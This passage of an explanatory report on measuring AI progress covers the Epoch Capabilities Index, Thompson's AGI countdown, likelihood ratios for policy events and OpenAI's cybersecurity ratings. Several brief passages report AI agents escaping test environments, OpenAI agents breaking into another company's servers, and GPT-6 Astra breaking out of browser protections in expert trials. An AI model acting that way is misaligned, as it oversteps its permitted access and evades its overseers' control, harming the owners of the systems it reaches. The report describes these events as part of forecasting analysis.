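| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.06 | 2.77 | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.07 | 2.01 | 56 |
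| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.22 | 1.15 | 28 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.55 | 2.33 | 49 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.71 | 3.16 | 47 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.48 | 0.77 | – |

GPT-6 Astra had taken the lead by the middle of September 2026, according to Epoch AI.

This record can date the first public model to reach a given score and show how long rivals took to catch up. Saying that the lead "changed hands" 17 times slightly exaggerates the competition, because in eight of those cases OpenAI overtook its own model. The leading company changed only nine times.

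Some of the changes of leader are also too small to trust. Four of the 17 margins are below one point, and re-estimating the index moved Gemini 3 Pro by almost that much. If a new leader had to win by at least a point, there would have been 13 changes. GPT-4's year at the top also depends on a small margin. A version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 125.98, only 0.21 points below GPT-4, and a slightly higher score would have ended GPT-4's lead early. The end date would then have been unclear, because the table names this version "Nov 2023" but dates it to 25 January 2024.

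A list of record holders can't show a decline, because it leaves out any model that scores below the record at the time. Seeing whether ordinary releases are improving requires looking at all the models.

### More releases, higher version numbers

If a company replaces its model every two months instead of every six, each new model will be about a third as large a step at the same rate of progress. Something like this happened on the ECI:

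| Period | New leaders | Average wait | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After o1-mini, up to GPT-5 | 5 | 66 days | 13.4 points | 14.8 points |
| After GPT-5, up to Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 44 days | 12.5 points | 14.9 points |

Models took the lead about 50% more often in the second period, but the best score rose at almost exactly the same rate. The Decoder similarly describes recent jumps as faster but smaller. Fewer new leaders can also produce a larger gain. Four models took the lead between February and June 2024 and together added 3.8 points, while o1-mini and o1 together added 12.7 later that year.

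Counting every release is even less informative than counting only new leaders. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. They add three rows to a chronology, but none of them beat Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro.

Version numbers are marketing decisions and have no fixed relation to ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.0 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, while Claude Opus 5 scored 3.9 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, and the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the March version. These drops are small enough to be estimation error, but neither release shows the improvement that a higher number or a later date suggests. Version numbers also don't always follow release order, since OpenAI released GPT-4.1 after GPT-4.5.

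### Models that exist before the public can use them

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Epoch AI's July newsletter, partners in the Project Glasswing programme had been using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. Epoch AI's September table omits Mythos Preview, and the best Anthropic model it lists for April is Claude Opus 4.7, with 155.93 points. The table therefore probably understates what Anthropic had at the time. METR, which measures models by the length of task they can complete, has data on some of Anthropic's unreleased models.

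A model with restricted access may still have wide effects. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview was released. Epoch AI thinks AI was probably finding them. Other models or greater human effort may have contributed, but a record limited to general releases would omit Mythos Preview, the most obvious candidate for explaining the increase.

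Some models never reach the public. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A chronology of general releases would omit Astra, although OpenAI had built and tested it. The database in *Records* labels models that the public can't access "Unreleased", which is better than leaving them out. Full names also matter, because a careless compiler could confuse the shelved Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol, which has a test result in Thompson's October entries.

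Training pauses can widen the gap between releases. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and the Associated Press reported a further pause in September in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*. A list of releases may show the same gap of a few months when a developer shelves a model, even though the model's new abilities already exist and have not been delayed as they would be by a pause.

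### Thompson's countdown

Thompson's list has a more ambitious aim than Epoch AI's. Each entry describes a development, and many give a percentage for how far the world has come towards AGI. The countdown was at 99% when he last updated the page, on 11 November 2026.

| Date | Countdown | Development that raised it to this value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 39% | DeepMind's Gato, one model that played Atari games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm |
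| March 2023 | 48% | GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | 64% | New mathematical results from a language model at Google DeepMind |
| December 2024 | 88% | OpenAI's o3 |
| November 2025 | 96% | A Google design for models that keep learning while in use |
| January 2026 | 97% | A plan to put Google's Gemini Robotics models into Boston Dynamics' Atlas robots |
| July 2026 | 98% | Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a whole humanoid robot |
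| September 2026 | 99% | Figure's Helix 2.5, which ran a robot that tidied, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes |

Thompson defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of a median human, including in the physical world. On the same page, he also requires it to understand the world at least as well as "any human, in practically every field". This second standard is much harder to meet and is close to his definition of superintelligence.

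He illustrates the easier version with a typical person, a 30-year-old woman in India who speaks two languages and can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture. In his notes for November 2026, furniture assembly keeps the countdown below 100%. But his checklist has a tick for furniture assembly under 2026, which may be a forecast or an oversight.

Thompson gives GPT-4 48%, while Hendrycks and colleagues gave it 27%. In October 2025 he put overall progress at 95%, while they gave GPT-5 57%. His scores are higher even though he requires a body and they left physical abilities out, which ought to make his scale stricter. Part of the difference is that Thompson compares AI with a median person instead of a well-educated one. He also combines the best robots and the best language models, since he doesn't require any single system to do everything.

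### How announcements move the number

Thompson has not published a formula for the countdown, so its changes depend on what impresses him. He raised it from 31% to 39% after Gato, the largest step since GPT-3. He raised it from 96% to 97% after the plan for the Atlas robots, although the companies had only announced their aims. Later entries report robots actually handling eggs, screwing in light bulbs and cracking eggs with one hand, but he left it at 97%.

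Some increases don't fit the definition. In December 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and Thompson raised the countdown from 56% to 61%. His entry lists the average human score as 34.5% and GPT-4's as 86.4%. AI had therefore passed the median human on this exam long before, and a few more points shouldn't have brought it closer to that standard.

Thompson's milestones have the same problem. He had said the countdown could not reach 60% without physical embodiment, but this exam result took it past 60%. His milestone for around 80% was a machine that could walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. In September 2024, he noted a video of a robot doing this but did not raise the number. That same month, he raised it from 76% to 81% for o1, which has no body. His checklist marked the coffee task as not done until 2026, well after the countdown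 had passed 80%.

The inclusion rule also changed over time. Thompson added four points for o3's results in science, mathematics and programming in 2024, but none for Astra's even stronger results in September 2026, because by then he was waiting for better learning, dexterity and senses. The later decision fits his definition better, but it means that points from 2024 and 2026 don't measure the same thing.

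Even the condition for completing the countdown has changed. In February 2025 Thompson wrote that it would reach 100% as soon as humanoid robots and multimodal models were combined. In September 2026 he wanted a robot to assemble multi-step objects "at average-human reliability", and in October he thought a single demonstration would be enough. A robot that builds one wardrobe on camera after forty failed attempts would meet the October condition but not the September one.

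### Why the countdown gives no rate of progress

Four readers' projections from 2023 appear on Thompson's page, each with a date for 100%:

| Made in | Method | Date for 100% | Countdown at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Asking GPT-4 | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | Polynomial regression | October 2026 | 99% |
| October 2023 | Chart by a reader | July 2026 | 98% |
| December 2023 | Asking GPT-4 | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

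All four were wrong, even about the countdown. The October 2026 projection missed by only one point, but the countdown can't go above 100% and has been at 94% or more since April 2025, so almost any late date would have produced a small error. Even an exact projection would have shown only that the reader could predict Thompson's judgement.

The ceiling also makes progress seem to slow down:

| Period | Rise in the countdown | Rise in the best ECI score |
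|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24 points | 16.5 points |
| 2025 | 8 points | 12.4 points |
| January–June 2026 | 1 point | 7.4 points |

Slower progress in robotics, which the ECI doesn't cover, is unlikely to explain even part of the difference. Thompson's November 2026 entry on Gemini Robotics 2.5 reports that the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid and from 5% to 100% for packing pastries with tongs. The countdown didn't move, because it was already at 99% and had almost no room to rise.

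Suppose someone tries to forecast AGI by extending the previous year's gain in a straight line:

| Date | Countdown | Points left | Gain over the previous year | Forecast for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64% | 36 | 25 | May 2025 |
| December 2024 | 88% | 12 | 24 | June 2025 |
| December 2025 | 96% | 4 | 8 | June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 99% | 1 | 3 (in 11 months) | March 2027 |

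Since the end of 2024 the forecaster would always have expected AGI within about six months. The points left fell from 36 to 12 to 4, or by two-thirds each year. A simple formula describes this, with *t* as the number of years since December 2023:

countdown = 100 − 36 × (1/3)ᵗ

This curve gives 88% for December 2024, 96% for December 2025 and 98.5% for November 2026, close to Thompson's figures, but it never reaches 100%. The same numbers can therefore support a forecast that the countdown will reach 100% in March 2027 or that it never will, and the countdown gives no basis for choosing between them.

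A measure can be useful even if it has a ceiling. Benchmarks have ceilings, but each point represents a certain number of correct answers, so researchers can check the score and estimate how much harder the remaining questions are. Thompson's points have no such unit, so the last one might take a week or a decade.

### What the list is still good for

Thompson's list is a useful index of announcements, especially in robotics, with dates and links to the original sources. He marks many entries "INFO" to show that they don't affect the percentage. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, he noted that he had already counted it in December, so he didn't count it again. He also states what he thinks is missing, so readers can disagree with him about something specific.

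Old entries record what people expected at the time. In November 2024 the mathematician Timothy Gowers said of FrontierMath that "getting even one question right would be well beyond what we can do now". Thompson sets this quotation beside the 25.2% score announced for o3 the following month. In June 2025 Terence Tao predicted that AI would fall short at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and in July OpenAI and Google reported gold-medal performances. Because Thompson chose these examples, they can't show how often experts are wrong, but dated quotations let readers check what experts predicted without relying on memory.

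Some entries also contain better measurements than the countdown. Epoch AI assembled a shoe rack, a bed frame and a chest of drawers from IKEA, made deliberate mistakes, and photographed each build. Models then had to find the mistakes or give the next step. The best score rose from 28% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 80% for GPT-6 Astra ten months later. These scores are comparable because they come from one test with one scoring rule. Over roughly the same ten months, the countdown rose from 96% to 99%. Finding a mistake in a photograph is much easier than assembling the furniture, however, and Thompson reports that Astra succeeded only 10% of the time at inserting parts with millimetre precision.

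## Weighing policy events and company declarations

Chronologies of AI often list laws, summits, open letters, safety warnings and announcements by executives alongside what the models did. These human actions are only indirect evidence of the models' abilities, because people react to rivals, elections and accidents as well as to what they think AI can do.

Politics can strongly affect AI policy, as an executive order that Donald Trump signed in June 2026 shows. The order lets developers give government agencies early access to their most powerful models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a May draft allowed 90 days for this review, that Trump delayed signing after industry objected, and that the final version allows 30. The shorter review period is not evidence that AGI is further away.

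Summits mostly follow a calendar, and India's AI summit was due in February 2026 regardless of what AI models could do by then. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that he didn't expect the summit to produce a treaty.

Open letters are harder to interpret because some signatories work on unreleased models. AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) reports that in 2023 the heads of top US labs joined hundreds of others in calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be taken as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. That statement was about how bad the outcome could be, not how soon AGI would arrive. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, writes in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) that they asked the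 US government to support international cooperation on how fast AI should be allowed to improve itself. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers earlier that month, and that accident alone might have persuaded many people to sign.

### How much an event should change an estimate

A forecaster can test any event by asking how much more likely it is if AGI is near than if it is far. The answer is a likelihood ratio:

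likelihood ratio = P(event, if AGI is near) / P(event, if AGI is far)

Suppose she calls AGI "near" if a system will meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition within three years, and she thinks the chance of that is 20%. Of 100 possible futures, AGI is near in 20 and far in 80. She expects a certain AI law to pass in 60% of the near futures and 40% of the far ones, a ratio of 1.5. The law therefore passes in 12 near futures and 32 far ones. If it passes, she is in one of those 44 futures, and her estimate should rise to 12/44, or about 27%.

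It is quicker to use odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375/1.375, or 27% again. An event with a ratio of 5 would give odds of 1.25, or 56%. An event that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave her estimate at 20%, even if it makes dramatic headlines.

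If the law fails, her estimate should fall to 14%, because the law fails in 8 near futures and 48 far ones. Chronologies seldom record laws that didn't pass or warnings that nobody issued, so a forecaster who relies on one will tend to raise her estimate repeatedly and never lower it.

She also has to avoid counting the same event twice. In September 2026 the Washington Post, Axios and The New Stack all covered the same briefing, at which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, talked about AGI. Once she has read one report, the other two are about equally likely whether AGI is near or far, so she should stay at 27%. If she instead gave each report a ratio of 1.5, her odds would be 0.25 × 1.5³ = 0.84, or 46%.

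These probabilities are guesses, and the hardest to estimate is usually how likely the event would have been even without progress toward AGI. Writing that estimate down at least lets other people dispute it.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and requires stronger safeguards for models that reach them. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Seven months later, OpenAI gave its first "Critical" rating, to GPT-6 Astra.

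The February rating was a precaution. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out. The security company Irregular also tested the model and reported in *Model Evaluation* that it was strong on well-defined tasks but completed none of the scenarios in the CyScenarioBench test.

Much more evidence supports the September rating. Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious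 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra used two unknown flaws during that test. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a browser's protections to run commands on the computer. It also gave an ordinary user account full control of an operating system.

These results are impressive, but they cover only a browser and an operating system, which is fewer than the "many" systems in the definition. They also all come from one domain. The designation doesn't cover planning a school timetable or learning a new job, and according to the February system card, GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach even High on AI self-improvement.

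The seven months between the ratings are a poor measure of speed, because the first rating was based on a suspicion and the second on a finding. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. The interval from the first suspicion to this one is six months. Even this interval doesn't show how fast capabilities advanced, because the amount of progress between High and Critical is unknown.

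A Critical rating is probably more likely if AGI is near, since finding and exploiting flaws takes programming skill and the ability to work unsupervised for long stretches, both useful in many other jobs. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable, which would raise the forecaster's estimate from 20% to 33%. If she has already raised her estimate because of Astra's other test results, it should rise less after the rating.

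### The EU's computing threshold

The European Union's AI Act singles out general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in under twelve days.

The threshold measures the computation that goes into a model rather than what the model can do. IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, a website run by a Swiss business school, notes that developers can use less precise arithmetic, with whole numbers in place of decimals, and lose little performance. Better training methods have a similar effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly matched GPT-5 at 90% lower training cost with its V3.2 model (IMD, 2026). Cost isn't the same as computation, but a model below the threshold could still be more capable than an older one above it.

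Legislators set the threshold in advance, and companies that spend more on training will cross it whether or not AGI is near. The threshold's existence therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The number of models above it mainly reflects how much developers are spending.

Another part of the EU's rules could produce better evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) explains that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model already on the market if its documentation is inadequate or a scientific panel raises an alert. Such an alert would at least concern what a particular model can do.

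### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the term his administration prefers to AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and these measures concern how the companies are supervised, not how capable their models are.

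The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes a month of reports about AI agents escaping their test environments, which ended with OpenAI cancelling a release over safety concerns. Fladgate says the cancellation prompted Trump and the Speaker of the House to call the heads of the AI labs to the White House. In the same month, however, Trump had dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" at the United Nations.

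Accidents like these would probably have led to some agreement even if AGI were decades away, because agents can do a great deal of damage without being able to do most human jobs. The companies also risked little by signing an agreement nobody can enforce. A ratio of 1.1 seems high, and a forecaster who has already counted the escapes and the cancelled release should add almost nothing for the agreement.

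Some details of US policy are also hard to use as evidence because they are secret. In August, the government and AI companies discussed another voluntary scheme for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government hasn't published the rules.

### Announcements that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, Brockman told reporters, "I think we're there." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that this was his personal belief and that he left users to decide whether the model qualified as AGI. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

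Brockman boasted about Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but he didn't name a test that a model must pass to count as AGI. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 had declined to treat the score as qualifying Astra as AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, offered his own test. He said he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't.

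Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared in September that AGI had arrived. He had said much the same in March, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and the two declarations can hardly both mark its arrival. Jacobs (2026) explains in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Fridman had defined AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied that this was already possible, but pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. He then put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

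Both men also had something to sell. TechSpot titled its article on Huang *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting it was "sort of" here.

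A seller might well announce AGI whether or not it had arrived, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A statement from Huang that AGI was a long way off would be stronger evidence, because it would go against his commercial interest.

### What a declaration used to cost

An AGI declaration by OpenAI would once have had legal consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, traces this to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, its main investor. Under a later agreement, which The Information reported in December 2024, OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

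That definition is easier to check than "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", but it has little to do with intelligence. A narrow system that designed one extremely profitable drug might meet it.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last through 2030 unless the panel verified such a declaration sooner. In February 2026 both companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it had not changed.

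Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement. The summary that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April mentions neither a declaration nor a panel. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison and The Verge both interpret this as the end of the AGI clause. The summary doesn't say so outright, but the published terms don't require anyone to verify a declaration.

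Brockman's words in September are therefore weaker evidence than a formal declaration would have been in March 2026, before the agreement changed. Outside experts would have reviewed such a declaration and could have rejected it in a dispute worth billions of dollars.

The table gives rough judgements for the four cases, each starting from 20%.

| Event | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is far | Ratio | 20% becomes |
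|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| The EU adopts a computing threshold | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| Companies sign a voluntary accord | 55% | 50% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Executives announce AGI without a test | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |

Multiplying all four ratios gives 2.64 and an estimate of 40%. That is too high, because the executives were talking about the same model that OpenAI had rated Critical, and the accord followed the cancelled release of that model's successor. An estimate only a little above 33% would be easier to defend.

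### The AI Safety Clock

Some organisations turn events like these into a single number. IMD, for example, uses a clock modelled on the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. On IMD's clock, midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled AGI", meaning AI that acts without human oversight, could do significant harm.

IMD follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds and combines what it finds with expert opinion. It considers how well AI reasons, how independently it acts and how much it can do in the physical world, along with laws and company safety policies. IMD doesn't publish the weight it gives each factor, so an outsider given the same news could not work out the time on its AI Safety Clock.

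The clock has moved towards midnight since IMD (2024) launched it. The table's last column gives the best Epoch Capabilities Index score at each date, from Epoch AI's list of record holders.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Best ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | 136.6 |
| September 2025 | 20 | 150.0 |
| March 2026 | 18 | 158.6 |

The clock moved nine minutes in the first year, including four in a single move that IMD (2025) attributed to the use of AI in weapons and the rise of AI agents. Over the next six months, the clock moved less than half as fast, but the best ECI score rose somewhat faster than it had in the first year. The clock was still at 18 minutes in early September 2026.

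IMD's reasons for the March move make the mismatch less surprising. IMD lists new models and robots, but also Ukraine's drone production, a Pentagon strategy and Trump's attempts to overturn state AI laws. It stresses that four leading companies released flagship models within 25 days, yet only two, from Google and OpenAI, set a new record on the ECI. A government could move this clock by repealing a law, even if no model had changed.

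This makes sense for a measure of danger, because a weak system with no safeguards may be riskier than a stronger one under close control. IMD thinks effective regulation could move the clock back. But this approach also means that the minutes to midnight don't measure distance to AGI. At the pace of the first year, the clock would reach midnight in March 2028, and at the pace of the following six months, it would do so in September 2030. IMD says it doesn't claim to predict uncontrolled AGI.

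The original Doomsday Clock shows that such minutes have little to do with time. It started at seven minutes to midnight in 1947 and had moved back to 17 minutes by 1991. Mawson (2026) reports in *‘AI helped push us to 85 seconds to midnight’* that it stood at 85 seconds in January 2026, partly because of AI.

If a forecaster has already weighed the releases and laws that led IMD to move its clock, she shouldn't count the move as well. IMD's list of what it will watch next may be more useful to her. For example, she could look for AI agents that work continuously across several organisations with little supervision.

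### Evidence the public cannot see

The best argument for taking events seriously is that some of the people behind them have seen more than the public has. OpenAI based its August warning about Astra on internal tests and issued it 27 days before it began releasing the model. Anyone who waited for outside benchmarks would have learned about Astra's cyber abilities later. The US government may also know things that never become public, because under the June order the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models the rules cover.

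The more often such people would speak up regardless of what they know, the less an outsider can learn from them. Suppose officials have a secret test that gives an alarming result in 50% of the futures where AGI is near and 10% of those where it is far. Someone who put the chance that AGI is near at 20% could raise that estimate to 56% after seeing an alarming result. The public sees only whether the officials issue a warning. If they warn only after an alarming result, the warning is as informative as the result. But suppose that in half of all cases they would issue a warning for political reasons, whatever the test found. Warnings would then come in 75% of near futures and 55% of far ones. A warning would be only about 1.4 times as likely in a near future as in a far one, compared with 5 times for the alarming result, and would raise the estimate only to 25%.

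An action or announcement is usually better evidence of progress when the company gives something up by making it. Huang gave up nothing by announcing AGI, but OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted its most advanced cyber functions, which it would have been less likely to do without strong results. OpenAI's label may also have been good publicity, since customers like powerful models, but a company that wanted only publicity could have praised the model and sold it without restrictions.

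Resigning is also a sacrifice. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at the company, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Their sincerity is hard to doubt. But Tang, a friend of both, says such claims are not new in AI circles. If people at the labs were already saying this when models were much weaker, hearing it again is little evidence that AGI has come closer, even if they are right about the danger.

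A lack of government objections can mislead in the same way. Brockman told reporters that the government had examined Astra before its release and hadn't asked for changes. But as The Next Web points out, the order gives the government no power to withhold approval, so the lack of objections doesn't show that Astra is safe or that officials found it unremarkable.

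## Combining many benchmarks into one index

LLaMA-7B, a small language model that Meta released in February 2023, solved 11% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 25% of the private problems in FrontierMath. FrontierMath is so much harder that GPT-5 is clearly far more than twice as good at mathematics, but the two scores don't show how much better it is. Giving both models the same test wouldn't help much, because LLaMA-7B would almost certainly score zero on FrontierMath and GPT-5 would solve nearly every problem in GSM8K.

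A benchmark poorly distinguishes models near the top or bottom of its scale. Strong models all score close to the maximum, and, as Epoch AI explains, a bad model and an extremely bad one both score near 0%. Models improve so quickly that they spend little time between these extremes, so no single benchmark covers the years from LLaMA-7B to GPT-5.

A chain of benchmarks can cover models as far apart in ability as LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 if some models have been tested on more than one benchmark. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, solved 91% of GSM8K but only 7% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a school mathematics contest. GPT-5 solved 87% of the same problems. GPT-4o mini's scores therefore link GSM8K, which suits LLaMA-7B, to OTIS Mock AIME, which suits GPT-5.

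### The formula behind the index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns such chains into numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the approach to item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI value, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α is how quickly scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

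*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, started from the simpler assumption that scores stay at zero while a test is too hard, then rise in a straight line with capability until it becomes too easy. The logistic curve is a smooth version of that line.

Suppose an invented benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2.

| Capability | α(C − D) | Expected score | Gain in score from the row above |
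|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 150 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 155 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 165 | 4 | 98% | 10 points |

The last step is twice as large as the others on the index but adds the least to the benchmark score. Anyone who looked only at the benchmark would think progress was coming to an end.

Two benchmarks can be equally difficult but have different slopes. Epoch AI gives both ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI-1 is better at separating models of similar ability, but it saturates sooner.

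The formula also works in reverse. If a model scores *p* on a benchmark, its estimated capability is

C = D + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / α

On the invented benchmark, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 index points, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 3.5. A few wrong answers in the official answer key could therefore noticeably change the estimate for a model scoring near 100%.

The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model of FrontierMath's Tier 4. A score of 50% would put an AI model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4. The toy model assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level. Epoch AI now assumes that the noise shrinks towards 0% and 100%, which would reduce the error of 4 to about 1.7. Under either assumption, placing a strong model accurately requires hard tests.

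### How shared models link two tests

Epoch AI has to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together because it knows none of them in advance. A small example with invented scores shows how this is possible. It uses an easy test and a hard test, both with an assumed slope of 0.2.

| Model | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% (5 points below its difficulty) | Not tested |
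| Middle | 88% (10 points above) | 12% (10 points below) |
| New | Not tested | 73% (5 points above) |

Middle's two results show that the hard test is 20 points more difficult than the easy one. Old is 5 points below the easy test and New is 5 points above the hard one, so New is 5 + 20 + 5 = 30 points more capable than Old, although they never took the same test.

New's estimated lead over Old depends on Middle's score on the hard test. If Middle's training data had included some of that test's questions and it had scored 27%, the hard test would seem only 15 points more difficult than the easy one, and New would seem only 25 points ahead of Old. Contamination in an older model can therefore make newer models look less advanced. The estimated lead also depends on the hard test's slope. If the slope were 0.1, the same scores would put New 45 points ahead.

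With real data, many models connect most pairs of tests, so one unusual model distorts the results less. These models also make it possible to estimate the slopes, which requires more than one linking model.

### Why the scale needs two anchors

The example gives the distance between Old and New but not their positions. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would keep the differences, and therefore the expected scores, the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave the expected scores unchanged. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero point or its unit, so someone has to fix two points, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

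Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An earlier edition of the index listed each reasoning setting separately and set GPT-5 at medium effort to 150. GPT-5 at high effort scored slightly lower, at 149.63.

Ho and colleagues used a different scale, on which 0 is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 at high effort scored 2.65. The conversion is

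ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81)

This formula gives values close to those in the September 2026 table, which Epoch AI calculated from a later set of results.

| Model | Value in Ho and colleagues | Converted to ECI | ECI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 126.7 | 126.5 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
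| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

The largest difference is 1.5 points, so adding about a year of new models and tests hardly changed the relative positions of the old ones.

The zero point of the ECI scale is arbitrary, so percentage differences between ECI scores are meaningless. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, but that doesn't make Astra 28% more capable. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 as its anchors, they would have scored 66 and 30, and Astra would have seemed more than twice as capable.

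Ho and colleagues suggest comparing gaps in scores to a familiar jump between models instead. GPT-5 scores about 24 points above GPT-4, so Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 is about two-thirds of a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump". This helps people who have used both GPT-4 and GPT-5, though they may disagree about how big that jump felt.

### Landmark values and their uncertainty

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
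|---|---|---|---|
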